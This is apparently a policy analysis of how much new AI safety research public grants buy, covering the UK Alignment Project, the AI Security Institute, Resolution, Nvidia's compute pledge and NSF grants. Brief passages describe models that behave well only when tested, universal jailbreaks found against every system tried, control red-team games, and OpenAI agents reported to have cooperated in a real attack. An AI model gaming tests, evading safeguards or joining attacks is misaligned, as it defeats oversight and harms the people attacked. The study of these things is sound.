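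Using the £2 as a value for M × (1 − q), the partners' money that is new to safety research, would be just as misleading, because the £2 covers all private research spending. If a public grant shows how to make AI agents more reliable and a company responds by doubling its spending on new agents, the grant has crowded in private research but perhaps no safety research.

### Higher pay instead of more research

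Public money can also raise the price of research without buying much more of it. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) points out that most research spending goes to pay and that the number of scientists changes slowly. Using national survey data, he found that scientists' pay rose significantly when the US government spent more on research, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30% to 50% too high.

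The additionality formula measures research in pounds, so it has the same weakness. In the first section's example, £10m of public money produced £6m of net new research. If that figure were 30% to 50% too high, the true figure would be between £4m and £4.6m. Goolsbee also argues that higher pay makes research more expensive for firms that receive no public money, so they do less of it. That loss belongs under d, the displacement term, even if no researcher changes jobs.

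More recent studies find similar effects on a smaller scale. In *Do Cash Windfalls Affect Wages?*, Howell and Brown used the energy department's ranked applicants to study how grants affected staff pay. Grants raised the earnings of people who already worked at the firm, especially those who had been there longer. But the firms also hired more people, so not all the money went into higher pay. Across wealthy countries, public subsidies increased research spending by more than they increased the number of researchers, according to a 2008 study by Wolff and Reinthaler that Fornaro cites. This also suggests that pay rose.

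In AI, frontier companies set the level of pay, and a public programme worth tens of millions of pounds is too small to raise it for machine learning engineers in general. A government that recruits from this wider group will have to pay high salaries from the start, but it won't push them up much further. There are far fewer experienced safety researchers, so if a government and Coefficient both try to hire the same few dozen people, much of the extra money could go into raising their salaries.

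Goolsbee's effect is weaker when research needs expensive computing, because safety researchers buy too little of the world's computing power to noticeably change its price. If a £10m programme spends half its money on computing, the correction of 30% to 50% applies only to the half spent on people. The programme then buys research worth £8.3m to £8.8m at the old prices, compared with £6.7m to £7.7m if it spends everything on pay.

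Applying for grants also takes researchers' time. Takalo and colleagues (2026), also in Fornaro's survey, concluded that Finland's direct research subsidies did more harm than good because of the cost of applying, whereas tax credits were worthwhile. If each of the 581 applicants to grantmaking.ai's first round spent two days on a proposal, they spent more than five years of working time in total, some of which would otherwise have gone into safety research.

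## The UK's Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to act as people intend. Other governments, companies and donors joined, and by February 2026 the pooled fund had over £27m for 60 projects. Perhaps half of that money pays for research that would not otherwise have happened. The plausible range is wide, from about £6m to £20m, mainly because the partners haven't said what they would have done with their money instead.

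### How the fund grew

The fund opened on 30 July 2025 with over £15m. According to the UK government's press release, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, researchers could apply for up to £1m in cash and a share of up to £5m in Amazon cloud computing credits. Private investors would also put venture capital into start-ups working on alignment.

Even £15m (about $20m) was a lot for this field. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, paid for about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. (Transformer, a publication on AI, gets most of its funding from the same donor.) Coefficient's much larger total for that year also covers work other than alignment.

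Researchers had six weeks to apply. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 of them (about 13%) and funded 60 of those (59%). The funded projects came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

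Ministers announced the winners in February 2026, along with new partners and £12m of extra funding. If the whole £27m goes to the 60 projects, the average is £450,000. At that average, the original £15m would have paid for about 33 projects and the extra £12m for the other 27.

### Who put in the money

| Type of partner | At the launch | Added by February 2026 | Amounts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
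| Governments and public agencies | UK AISI, UKRI, ARIA, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR | Australia's AI Safety Institute | CIFAR: 1m Canadian dollars |
| Companies | Anthropic, Amazon Web Services | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI: £5.6m; Amazon: up to £5m of computing credits |
| Donors and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy | None |

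CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that gets money from the Canadian, Alberta and Québec governments and from private donors. Renaissance Philanthropy helps administer OpenAI's grant, so it may not have added its own money.

The government's share of the £27m is undisclosed, but it can be at most £21.4m because OpenAI contributed £5.6m. If the £27m also includes all of Amazon's credits, the maximum falls to £16.4m, or 61% of the total. The actual share must be lower still, because Anthropic, Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences and others also contributed.

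The partners fund some projects individually. DSIT, the institute's parent department, pays for a German project on how models behave in tests, and CIFAR pays for four Canadian projects. The Alignment Project is therefore closer to a shared application process, in which several funders choose from the same proposals, than to a single fund. That should stop two partners from unknowingly paying for the same work. But Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor, isn't listed as a partner, so the process doesn't show what it would have funded.

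### How the institute chose projects

Applicants began with an expression of interest. They had 500 words to describe the problem and how they would solve it, 500 for their timetable and expected results, and 200 to justify the budget. They also listed up to five earlier pieces of relevant work. After basic legal and financial checks, the institute judged each proposal on five criteria, set out in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*:

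- **Relevance:** does the research fit the fund's priorities?
- **Feasibility:** can the team finish it in the time and budget proposed?
- **Innovation:** does it go beyond small improvements to existing work?
- **Actionability:** will it produce something that developers or governments can use?
- **Team:** do the researchers have the expertise and track record to deliver it?

A proposal had to pass all five. Shortlisted teams then had four weeks to improve their plans and budgets with a "research sponsor", an expert the institute assigned. The sponsor took no part in the final assessment, to avoid becoming the team's advocate. A separate panel reviewed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. Each partner could also score proposals by its own criteria, which the institute didn't publish.

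None of the five criteria concerns whether the work would happen without the grant, and the first-stage form has no field for other funding. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI partly made up for this by telling applicants to declare any co-funding and to explain in the budget section why they needed its money. But almost any university team can truthfully say that it has no spare money for a new project, so the assessors can't tell from that answer whether a donor would have paid.

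The institute had set a stricter requirement in an earlier scheme. According to UK AISI's *Grants*, its Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, offers up to £200,000 per project and calls for "research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". Applicants can easily claim to meet this requirement, but it at least gives assessors a reason to refuse a project that already has a willing donor.

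Some of the Alignment Project's rules probably favoured teams that could have found money elsewhere. Assessors wanted evidence that applicants had done similar work successfully. The fund would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the skills already. It also preferred projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement. It allowed extra time for recruitment, but a team that can start that quickly usually has its researchers in place. If those researchers were already working on AI safety, the grant may have taken them away from something useful.

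However, two of UK AISI's choices make it less likely that an existing safety donor would have paid for the same work. UK AISI said in a post on the forum LessWrong that it had deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the safety community underrated. It also invited people from other disciplines who had never considered alignment.

### Five of the funded projects

**LawZero** is the clearest case of a team that already had money. It had raised about $35m before Canada and Germany promised it more. Its project is part of its Scientist AI system. One component tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it. A second proposes explanations and a third checks them. The second and third communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.

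A grant at the fund's usual maximum of £1m would be less than 4% of that $35m, so LawZero would almost certainly have built Scientist AI without it. But LawZero only does safety research, so it would spend any money the grant saved on more of it. Both p and r are therefore close to 1, and the grant adds nearly its full value to LawZero's research. LawZero's founder, Yoshua Bengio, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI said that it would take conflicts of interest into account when assessing proposals, but did not say how.

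**The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen**, Germany, is studying "test awareness", a model's ability to detect when it is being tested. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass them and still be dangerous in use. The British grant pays five researchers to work on this full-time for two years, according to the ELLIS Institute (2026), and the team plans to release its tests, data and code openly.

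The project's three leaders, Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, all run groups that work on AI safety. But Andriushchenko arrived in September 2025, the month of the application deadline, and Abdelnabi arrived a month later. New group leaders need money to hire, so the grant may have made their groups larger without changing what they study. How much this adds to the field depends on where the five researchers came from. The field gains a researcher if a statistics student moves into safety, but it gains little if the person would otherwise have joined another safety group. Frontier companies also need to know whether their models behave differently in tests, but they might not publish what they learn.

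**Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT** are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They are applying that work to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should be made to forget, which hardly arises with people. They look like the newcomers the institute hoped to attract. Without the grant they would presumably have carried on with economics, so the project displaces little or no safety research. An economics funder might otherwise have supported it, though, in which case the grant freed that funder's money for other economics. For a project like this, p is probably low, but r is probably low too.

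**Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford** are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's internal numbers during training. With today's optimisers, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had already developed an alternative whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer solutions. The grant lets the team test the new optimiser on a larger scale.

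This project therefore builds on earlier work, and the grant mainly makes that work larger and perhaps faster. The team is also testing whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. An AI company would have commercial reasons to pay for that part.

**Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta** is estimating the probability of failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. If a model fails once in a million attempts, a tester needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Jiang plans to adapt statistical methods that other fields use for rare events. Each of the four Canadian projects, including hers, receives 165,000 Canadian dollars for one year and possibly a second, according to *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

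CIFAR pays for these projects through a safety research programme that already had 12 others. Three of the four leaders, including Jiang, also hold research chairs that CIFAR supports. CIFAR might well have funded some of this work without the British scheme. The exception may be the project led by Yonatan Kahn of the University of Toronto, who doesn't hold one of the chairs and uses simulated data from particle physics to study how models learn.

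UK AISI chose the first, third and fourth of these five to show the range of its portfolio, so the five are not a random sample of the 60. The public announcements also give little information about the teams' other grants. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford often have several, and one of those might have covered a small version of the project.

### Was the partners' money new?

OpenAI's £5.6m contribution allowed the fund to support more projects, about 12 at the average grant size. Those teams may not have received money from the Alignment Project otherwise. The institute already had more good proposals than money, and OpenAI did not interfere with the selection process, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*.

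That doesn't show whether the money was new to safety research. OpenAI might have given the same amount to another outside group, or spent it on its own safety staff. It argues that independent researchers are better able to explore unusual ideas, while companies are better at work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. If so, even money taken from its internal safety budget might do more good outside the company. OpenAI also benefits from appearing beside ministers at an international summit, and might have sought that publicity another way without the fund. Some of the £5.6m is probably new, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

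Amazon's credits are more likely to be new support, because a cloud business has no obvious safety grants programme to divert them from. Like Nvidia's gift, though, they may be worth less than their list price.

Most of the smaller partners already spend money on AI safety. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund exists to fund such work, so anything it gave would have gone to the field anyway unless its donors gave more because of the Alignment Project. Schmidt Sciences and CIFAR have their own safety programmes. Venture investors who back safety start-ups would presumably have looked for similar companies without the British government's help.

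Such partners can still benefit from joining. Several donors have too few staff to assess proposals, and the institute gave them a list of 101 proposals that experts had already checked and helped to improve. A donor who moves £1m from an average project to an excellent one improves the research without increasing spending on safety, a benefit that the additionality formula leaves out.

### An estimate

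For this calculation, G is the money from DSIT and M is everything else. M includes other public agencies' contributions, because ARIA or CIFAR might have spent theirs on safety anyway. The real split is unknown, so the figures of £12m for G and £15m for M are assumptions. The other values below are judgements based on the evidence above, and someone else could reasonably choose different ones.

| Term | Low | Central | High | Net new research, low to high (£m) |
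|---|---|---|---|---|
| p, public money for projects with another payer | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 14.2 to 12.8 |
| r, freed money that stays in safety | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 12.5 to 14.3 |
| q, partners' money that would have gone to safety anyway | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 16.8 to 10.4 |
| d, research lost to displacement | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 15.2 to 11.2 |

The last column shows what happens when one term changes and the others keep their central values. With all four at the centre:

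0.85 × [12 × (1 − 0.35 + 0.35 × 0.7) + 15 × (1 − 0.65)] = £13.6m

The central value of p is well below the 0.8 in the illustration for American health grants because the institute looked for neglected subjects and newcomers. But teams like LawZero and the ELLIS groups could probably have raised money elsewhere, and Coefficient Giving has become much more generous since the fund opened, so the value is not lower still. r is set at 0.7 on the assumption that most of the alternative funders are safety donors, but that some are companies or ordinary science funders.

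If OpenAI's money and Amazon's credits make up £10.6m of the £15m, half of that £10.6m is new to safety, and 95% of the remaining £4.4m would have gone to the field anyway, then q is 0.63. The central value for d is low because some projects are led by economists, physicists and statisticians, who had less safety work to give up.

The fund adds £6.4m of research if every term takes its least favourable value, and £19.8m if every term takes its most favourable value. The result also depends on the assumed split. With the central values, it is £11.7m if the department gave £8m, and £15.4m if it gave £16m.

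In the central estimate, the department gets slightly more than £1 of new research for each £1 it spends. This is a decent result, but much less impressive than the headline figures imply. On the assumed split, each pound from the department came with £1.25 from partners, of which only about 44p was new to the field. Most of the new research comes from the department's own money, because most of the money it frees probably stays in the field.

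### Following the teams that missed out

The 41 shortlisted proposals that the fund refused are a good way to test this estimate. They passed the first assessment, so they resemble the successful proposals much more closely than the 700 or so that the institute rejected earlier do. The institute also has contact details for every applicant. The guidance requires a final report from each funded team but doesn't mention following up with unfunded teams.

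An evaluator could contact all 101 teams one year and two years after the decisions. The evaluator would ask the refused teams whether they went ahead, how much of the original plan they carried out, when they started and who paid, and would check their answers against published papers, code and grant databases. At two days per team for each round, the study would take one person less than two years, a small cost compared with the £27m fund.

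If 20 of the 41 refused projects went ahead with other funding, p would be about 0.5. If these teams are typical of those the fund might support in future, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way. That would rule out little more than the most extreme values of p.

Asking who paid would help estimate r, and asking what the researchers did after the refusal would help estimate d. If most went on to other safety projects, the successful teams probably gave up similar projects to take their grants. Displacement is small if most went back to economics or physics.

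The fund is too small for a useful comparison of proposals just above and just below the funding line. If nine of the ten weakest funded teams carried out their projects, compared with five of the ten strongest rejected teams, the estimated effect of funding would be 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 36 points. Partners could also choose projects by their own criteria, so the line may not be sharp.

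The refused teams also had four weeks of expert help with their proposals from the research sponsors, which may have made it easier for them to find another donor. If so, some projects that went ahead after a refusal would have done so partly because of the Alignment Project, and the evaluator would overestimate p. The evaluator could get an idea of how much the help mattered by including some of the best proposals that missed the shortlist, since those teams didn't receive it.

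None of this would reveal much about q, the term that affects the estimate most. To estimate q, we would need the partners to publish how much they gave, which budget it came from and whether that budget grew. OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences and CIFAR could do so now with very little effort.

### No second round in 2026

When the government announced the first grants in February 2026, it expected to open a second round that summer. The project's website still gave that date in March (UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*). By August, according to the project's home page (UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*), the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026" but expected to offer other grants to academics.

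The website gave no reason and didn't name a replacement. The institute's planned budget fell that year, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist when the fund began, has left. Either could help explain the decision, as could a wish to see the first results before spending more.

The change affects what a follow-up study would find. The institute had told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their proposals and reapply, so some may have spent the first half of 2026 waiting instead of looking for other donors. A survey in that period would have found few projects under way and underestimated p. A survey in 2027 would be more reliable because the teams will have had time to look elsewhere.

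It also matters for the teams that won. The ELLIS grant runs out around early 2028, and the Canadian projects could end a year earlier. Established safety groups can ask Coefficient or Schmidt Sciences for more money. The economists and physicists have fewer contacts in the field. Without another grant, some of them will probably return to their old subjects just when they have learned enough about alignment to be useful.

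## The UK AI Security Institute and Resolution

Besides giving grants, the UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers. They test AI models before release, write testing software and study how to keep AI systems under control. A nonprofit could do much of this with the same budget, but it would have no minister to argue for it when a company or a foreign government refused access to a model.

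In 2026 the institute's chief scientist and several colleagues left to start a nonprofit called Resolution, and Coefficient Giving promised it $160m. So a donor will now pay for the kind of alignment research the British government had been funding. It is much less clear that any donor would have done so in 2023, when the government set up the institute.

### What the institute's researchers do

The institute tests what AI models can do, such as hacking or giving expert help with biology, and how easily someone could get round their safeguards. In December 2025 it published its first report on trends across these tests. According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats a model's safety rules in general,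 rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. Companies also look for such flaws and would have found some of these themselves. The institute's contribution is finding those the companies would have missed or found too late, and nobody has published a count of them.

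The institute also gives away Inspect, software for testing AI models. DSIT calls it an international reference point, and AI safety nonprofits have adopted the institute's tools. Suppose ten groups would each have spent £300,000 a year on their own testing software. If they all use Inspect instead, they save £3m a year, which the nonprofits among them can spend on other safety work. The saving is smaller if one of the ten would have released its own software for free.

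Other research needs even less contact with the companies. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking skills of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. It found that two recent open models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. Its staff have also published a study in *Science* of how AI systems persuade people.

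The institute's researchers began working on AI control before any company had defences for them to test, so they played games in which one team designed safeguards against a misbehaving model and another tried to beat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since started monitoring their own models for misbehaviour, according to *Reflections on AISI*, a farewell post by Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist. Irving doesn't claim that the institute's work caused this, and Redwood Research had developed the same approach with philanthropic money.

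### What depends on being part of government

Irving wrote that some of the institute's work is good because the institute is part of the government, and some because it is an independent research organisation with talented staff. Only the first kind of work has to be done by a government body.

Access to unreleased models looks like the clearest example, but the institute has no legal power to demand it. It relies on voluntary agreements, which failed twice in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, though it had given access to similar American bodies, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg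 (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A British nonprofit would also have lost access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic gave the model to no organisation outside the United States, and the nonprofit would have had no minister to lobby for it. An American nonprofit might never have lost access. Narayan didn't promise that the arrangement would last. He said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister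 says*).

Voluntary access also creates a conflict of interest. Taxpayers pay the institute's staff, unlike the company-paid testers who worried Delaney and colleagues, but the staff still need a company's goodwill to see its next model.

The institute's official standing is harder to replace. In his first days there, Irving helped check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, promises that AI companies made at an international summit in 2024. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, quoted a letter from the institute to a parliamentary committee and called for an agreement on AI among the G20 countries (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). The letter warned that current safety techniques might not be adequate for much more capable systems. Many nonprofits have given similar warnings, but a prime minister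 can more easily cite his own government's scientists.

A government institute can also work with classified information. Staff with security clearance could, for example, compare a model's capabilities with what the intelligence agencies know about real attackers. Outsiders can't judge how much this adds, because the work would be secret.

| Work | What government status adds | Could a nonprofit do it? |
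|---|---|---|
| Testing unreleased models | Ministers who can argue for access | Partly, if companies agree |
| Inspect | Little | Yes |
| Testing open models | Little | Yes |
| Research on control and alignment | Little | Yes, and several do |
| Advising ministers and security agencies | A lot | Only from outside |

However, the same budget might pay for fewer researchers at a nonprofit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that the institute attracts strong technical staff on lower salaries than companies pay. Some of them presumably accept less because they want to work in government, so a nonprofit might have to offer more.

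### A hacking test and an investigation by METR

The institute's work on hacking shows how these advantages combine. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated computer network for a fictional company with valuable research to steal. The institute had expected the test to remain useful for months, but two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it the first time. GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

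The network had no human defenders, and the institute tested the models without the safeguards that normally stop them from helping with attacks (The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026)). So the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released model to break into a well-defended company. The institute still considers the result a minimum estimate of what the models can do, partly because they carried out original security research that it hadn't seen from earlier models.

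METR, the nonprofit that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, did comparable work a few months earlier. It studied how OpenAI's agents had behaved and cooperated in a real attack, while the institute measured what newer models could do in a simulated one. METR had outside help from Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who according to Coefficient Giving worked on an independent investigation of the attack. METR needed OpenAI's records to examine the agents' reasoning, and the institute needed the company to switch off the safeguards.

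With five months and enough good engineers, METR could probably have built something like Zero Energy. The institute's place in government mattered more once it had the results. It gave them to the prime minister before his appearance in parliament and published them the next day, 1 December. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, then urged organisations to disconnect systems that didn't need the internet and to rehearse their response to an attack. One of the centre's technology chiefs said none of this advice was new, only more urgent. If organisations act sooner as a result, the institute's government status has made the research more useful without increasing the amount of it.

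### How Irving came to lead Resolution

Irving had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he agreed to join the institute in December 2023, and he started in April 2024. In *Why I joined AISI*, he argued that coordination on AI was important and under-resourced. He expected to set technical research aside and advise on policy, because he thought most of the safety work he would want to do belonged inside the companies. By the time he left, he considered this "a bad take". He now thought that company teams pursue too narrow a range of ideas, and that independent groups could try others.

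In his farewell post, he gives family reasons for leaving London for the San Francisco Bay Area and says he will remain an adviser to the institute. He already planned to start a nonprofit, which launched as Sequent; Clark (2026) reported the launch in the newsletter *Import AI 461* on 15 June. Two weeks after the launch, the founders discovered that a friend's start-up had the same name, and they renamed the nonprofit Resolution (Irving, *We're changing our name*).

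Resolution's launch post lists seven founders. Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from the institute. Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More researchers from both organisations joined them. Resolution planned to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and some people working from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

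The institute's founders brought with them research on scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In one method, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a weaker judge can reach the right answer. Resolution wants to prove that, under stated assumptions, training with such methods for long enough and on enough data makes unsafe behaviour tolerably rare. Nobody has such a proof for the neural networks that companies use, and Resolution doesn't expect to find one. Instead, it hopes to bring real training closer to the conditions in which a proof would hold.

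Timaeus works on a gap in this plan, which is that training may never reach the safe outcome a debate has in theory. It studies how a network changes during training, which might show when to intervene and which outcomes training can reach. Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the mathematics and experimental work, because it fears that more capable systems will arrive within a few years. It admits that all its research bets could fail.

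Holness-Tofts and Pfau were on the team that ran the Alignment Project, so the scheme lost them as well as Irving. This makes it more likely that the departures explain the lack of a second round in 2026, though the institute hasn't given a reason.

At its launch, Resolution hoped to raise $100m to $150m. Coefficient Giving then promised $108m, plus $52m that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The grant is Coefficient's largest for AI safety so far. It took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's grant announcement. The news site NeuronFeed had reported the grant by 14 August, so the first conversation took place no later than 3 July. The whole grant is more than four times the size of the Alignment Project, which supports 60 teams, and the $108m alone is about three times its size.

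### What the grant does and doesn't show

Coefficient's decision is good evidence that a team like this could find private money in 2026. If a government offered to fund similar work by equally well-known people today, the share of its money going to projects that someone else would fund (p) might be close to 1. The government would then mostly be freeing Coefficient's money for other safety research that Coefficient chose.

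The same p would not apply to 2023 or 2024. The $160m is almost as much as Coefficient committed to all its work on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. Resolution's case for a large organisation also rests on recent progress. It says that AI programming agents improved enough in late 2025 to make automated experiments feasible, and that the progress in mathematics came in the months before its launch. A donor who received the same plan in 2023 would have had good reasons to turn it down.

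Irving had not proposed such a plan in 2023 either. Without the institute, he might have stayed at DeepMind, since he then believed that companies were the best place for the research he cared about. His time in government seems to have changed his mind, although he might have reached the same view elsewhere.

How much the team owes to the institute is a matter of judgement. Resolution says that the alignment team's experience working with Timaeus was one of the main reasons they joined forces. Choosing among hundreds of alignment proposals must also have taught the team a lot about who was working on what. But Irving had helped establish training on human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind long before he joined the institute, and Murfet had given up a permanent university post to work on alignment. Coefficient may have funded them largely for what they had done earlier.

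As with the energy firms Howell studied, public money may have helped the team attract private money later. But Howell could compare many firms, whereas Resolution is a single case, with no similar team that spent the same years without a government job. An evaluator could learn more by asking the founders which other jobs they had considered, and asking Coefficient what it would have offered them two years earlier.

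Resolution's effect on the amount of research is smaller than one would expect from $160m. All seven founders came from organisations that already worked on alignment. Resolution wants experienced researchers and doesn't plan to train beginners. It acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of people able to start new organisations. Its target of 40 to 80 staff equals 7% to 13% of the 604 technical researchers counted in the field in 2025, though some will be engineers and administrators from outside the field. Until it recruits them, much of what it adds will be computing power and the chance for its researchers to work together.

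The founders' departure also frees their salaries for the institute to spend. Here private money frees public money, rather than the reverse, because a private donor now pays people the government used to employ. If the institute replaces them with newcomers to alignment, the field grows. If it spends the money on more hacking tests, it gives up some alignment theory for work that makes better use of its position in government.

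### Nvidia's gift of computing power

Resolution is a case of a donor taking over work that the government had supported. Nvidia may be adding to such work with its pledge of computing power, valued at $250m over five years, for research on the safety and security of AI agents. CNA reported the pledge on 14 October 2026. According to Nvidia's announcement, most of the computing power will go to British safety researchers generally, and the rest to two new university laboratories and Imperial College London.

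BOLD, led by the University of Oxford, develops AI systems that learn more efficiently and work alongside people. SOFAIR, led by University College London, designs open-source AI that can run on ordinary hardware. The two laboratories share up to £60m of public money over six years from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, plus public computing worth tens of millions of pounds (UK government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*). The government had first planned one laboratory with £40m. Imperial is a partner in BOLD, but Nvidia lists Imperial's work on robotics and safety engineering separately and names no public programme funding it.

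Nvidia's gift is worth about £187m, so a minister could claim that each public pound had attracted more than three pounds from Nvidia. Public funding could plausibly have attracted some of the gift, since the government announced the laboratories on 23 June and Nvidia made its pledge less than four months later. Without the laboratories, Nvidia would have had fewer obvious places to send the computing.

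But one of Nvidia's executives says the company had already given grants, computing and engineering help to the teams behind BOLD as part of a "longstanding collaboration" (University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches with ambitious call*). Nvidia also had a large commercial interest in Britain, having promised in September 2025 to invest £2bn in the country's AI start-ups (NVIDIA, 2025). The new gift will pass through British cloud companies that are Nvidia's partners, and some of the research will use Nvidia's own security software. If researchers build their tools around its products, Nvidia may gain customers.

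The pledge could add safety research even if Nvidia would have given the same universities as much computing without it. The two laboratories receive public funding to make AI cheaper, more dependable and easier to use, and neither is mainly a safety project. If Nvidia's support would otherwise have gone to general AI research and now goes to work on safe agents, it is new to safety, and q in the formula is low. The risk is that the laboratories carry on with the work they had planned and describe more of it as safety research. Nvidia and its partners have yet to settle the technical and commercial terms, so they could still define what counts as safety research.

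A rough example with invented percentages shows how much less than the announced $250m the government's programmes could have attracted. Suppose the researchers would value the computing at half its list price, or $125m. If 40% of that would have supported safety research anyway, $75m is new to the field. If there is also a one in three chance that Nvidia made the pledge because of the programmes, the expected amount they attracted is $25m, a tenth of the announced sum. Nvidia could replace some of these percentages with real figures by publishing what it gave British universities before the pledge. It would also help to know whether the company has made similar gifts in countries that spend less on AI research.

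### The institute's smaller grants

According to the AI Security Institute, its first grant scheme, Systemic Safety Grants, opened on 15 October 2024 and offered up to £200,000 per project. The institute chose 20 projects, so the grants total at most £4m. The projects examine the risks of using AI in settings such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids. Some may fall outside technical safety research, because the scheme also covers how AI affects social and economic systems.

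The Challenge Fund makes grants of a similar size. Although it asks for work that would not happen without the grant, its payment rules may favour teams that already have money. UK AISI says the fund normally pays monthly in arrears, once a team has reported on its milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can cover a researcher's salary until the money arrives, but a new nonprofit may be unable to, even though it is less likely to have another way to fund the project.

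UK AISI's grants page lists no evaluation of either scheme. Because the awards are so small, a full statistical study would cost more than its findings would be worth, but following up the rejected applicants would be cheap.

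## American federal grants: Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and AI Forge

Two American programmes offer universities grants for technical AI safety. Each public dollar probably buys 50 to 65 cents of research that would not otherwise happen. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which took applications in 2023 and 2024, combined about $15m of public money with $5m from the donor now called Coefficient Giving. Its first round mostly funded work on robots, vehicles and other autonomous systems. AI Forge, which began in June 2026, has $40m and a national-security purpose. Its organisers say it complements companies' research instead of duplicating it, although companies helped choose its topics.

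### A donor's money in a government programme

In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for proposals that offered $20m over two rounds. Small projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Large ones could receive up to $1.5m over four years but had to include experiments on a real system. NSF planned to fund up to five small and four large projects in each round, which would total $10m if every project received the maximum.

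Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $5m grant to NSF for the programme, which NSF would pass on to the winning teams. NSF also named Good Ventures as a partner, but Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation and normally funds what Open Philanthropy recommends, so the $5m is probably the donors' whole contribution. In that case, the government's share is $15m, or three quarters of the total. NSF barred universities from promising their own money.

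The call defined safety broadly. It covered systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions, overconfident systems, and systems that competently pursue a goal nobody intended. The last of these is close to what alignment researchers worry about. The call also invited work on the internal logic of trained models. NSF excluded research on defending systems against attackers and projects that would make a system safer only by making it more accurate. The latter exclusion was a sensible guard against funding work that would happen anyway, because companies already pay for accuracy.

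### What the first round paid for

NSF (2023) announced $10.9m for the first round on 31 October 2023. The money went to 11 projects, about $1m each, or $250,000 to $330,000 a year for a project lasting three or four years. Six of the 11 involve more than one university or institute.

NSF's summaries of the projects fall into four groups.

| Subject | Projects | Lead universities and partners |
|---|---|---|
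| Vehicles, robots and power grids | 3 | Princeton; Virginia; Virginia Tech with Berkeley |
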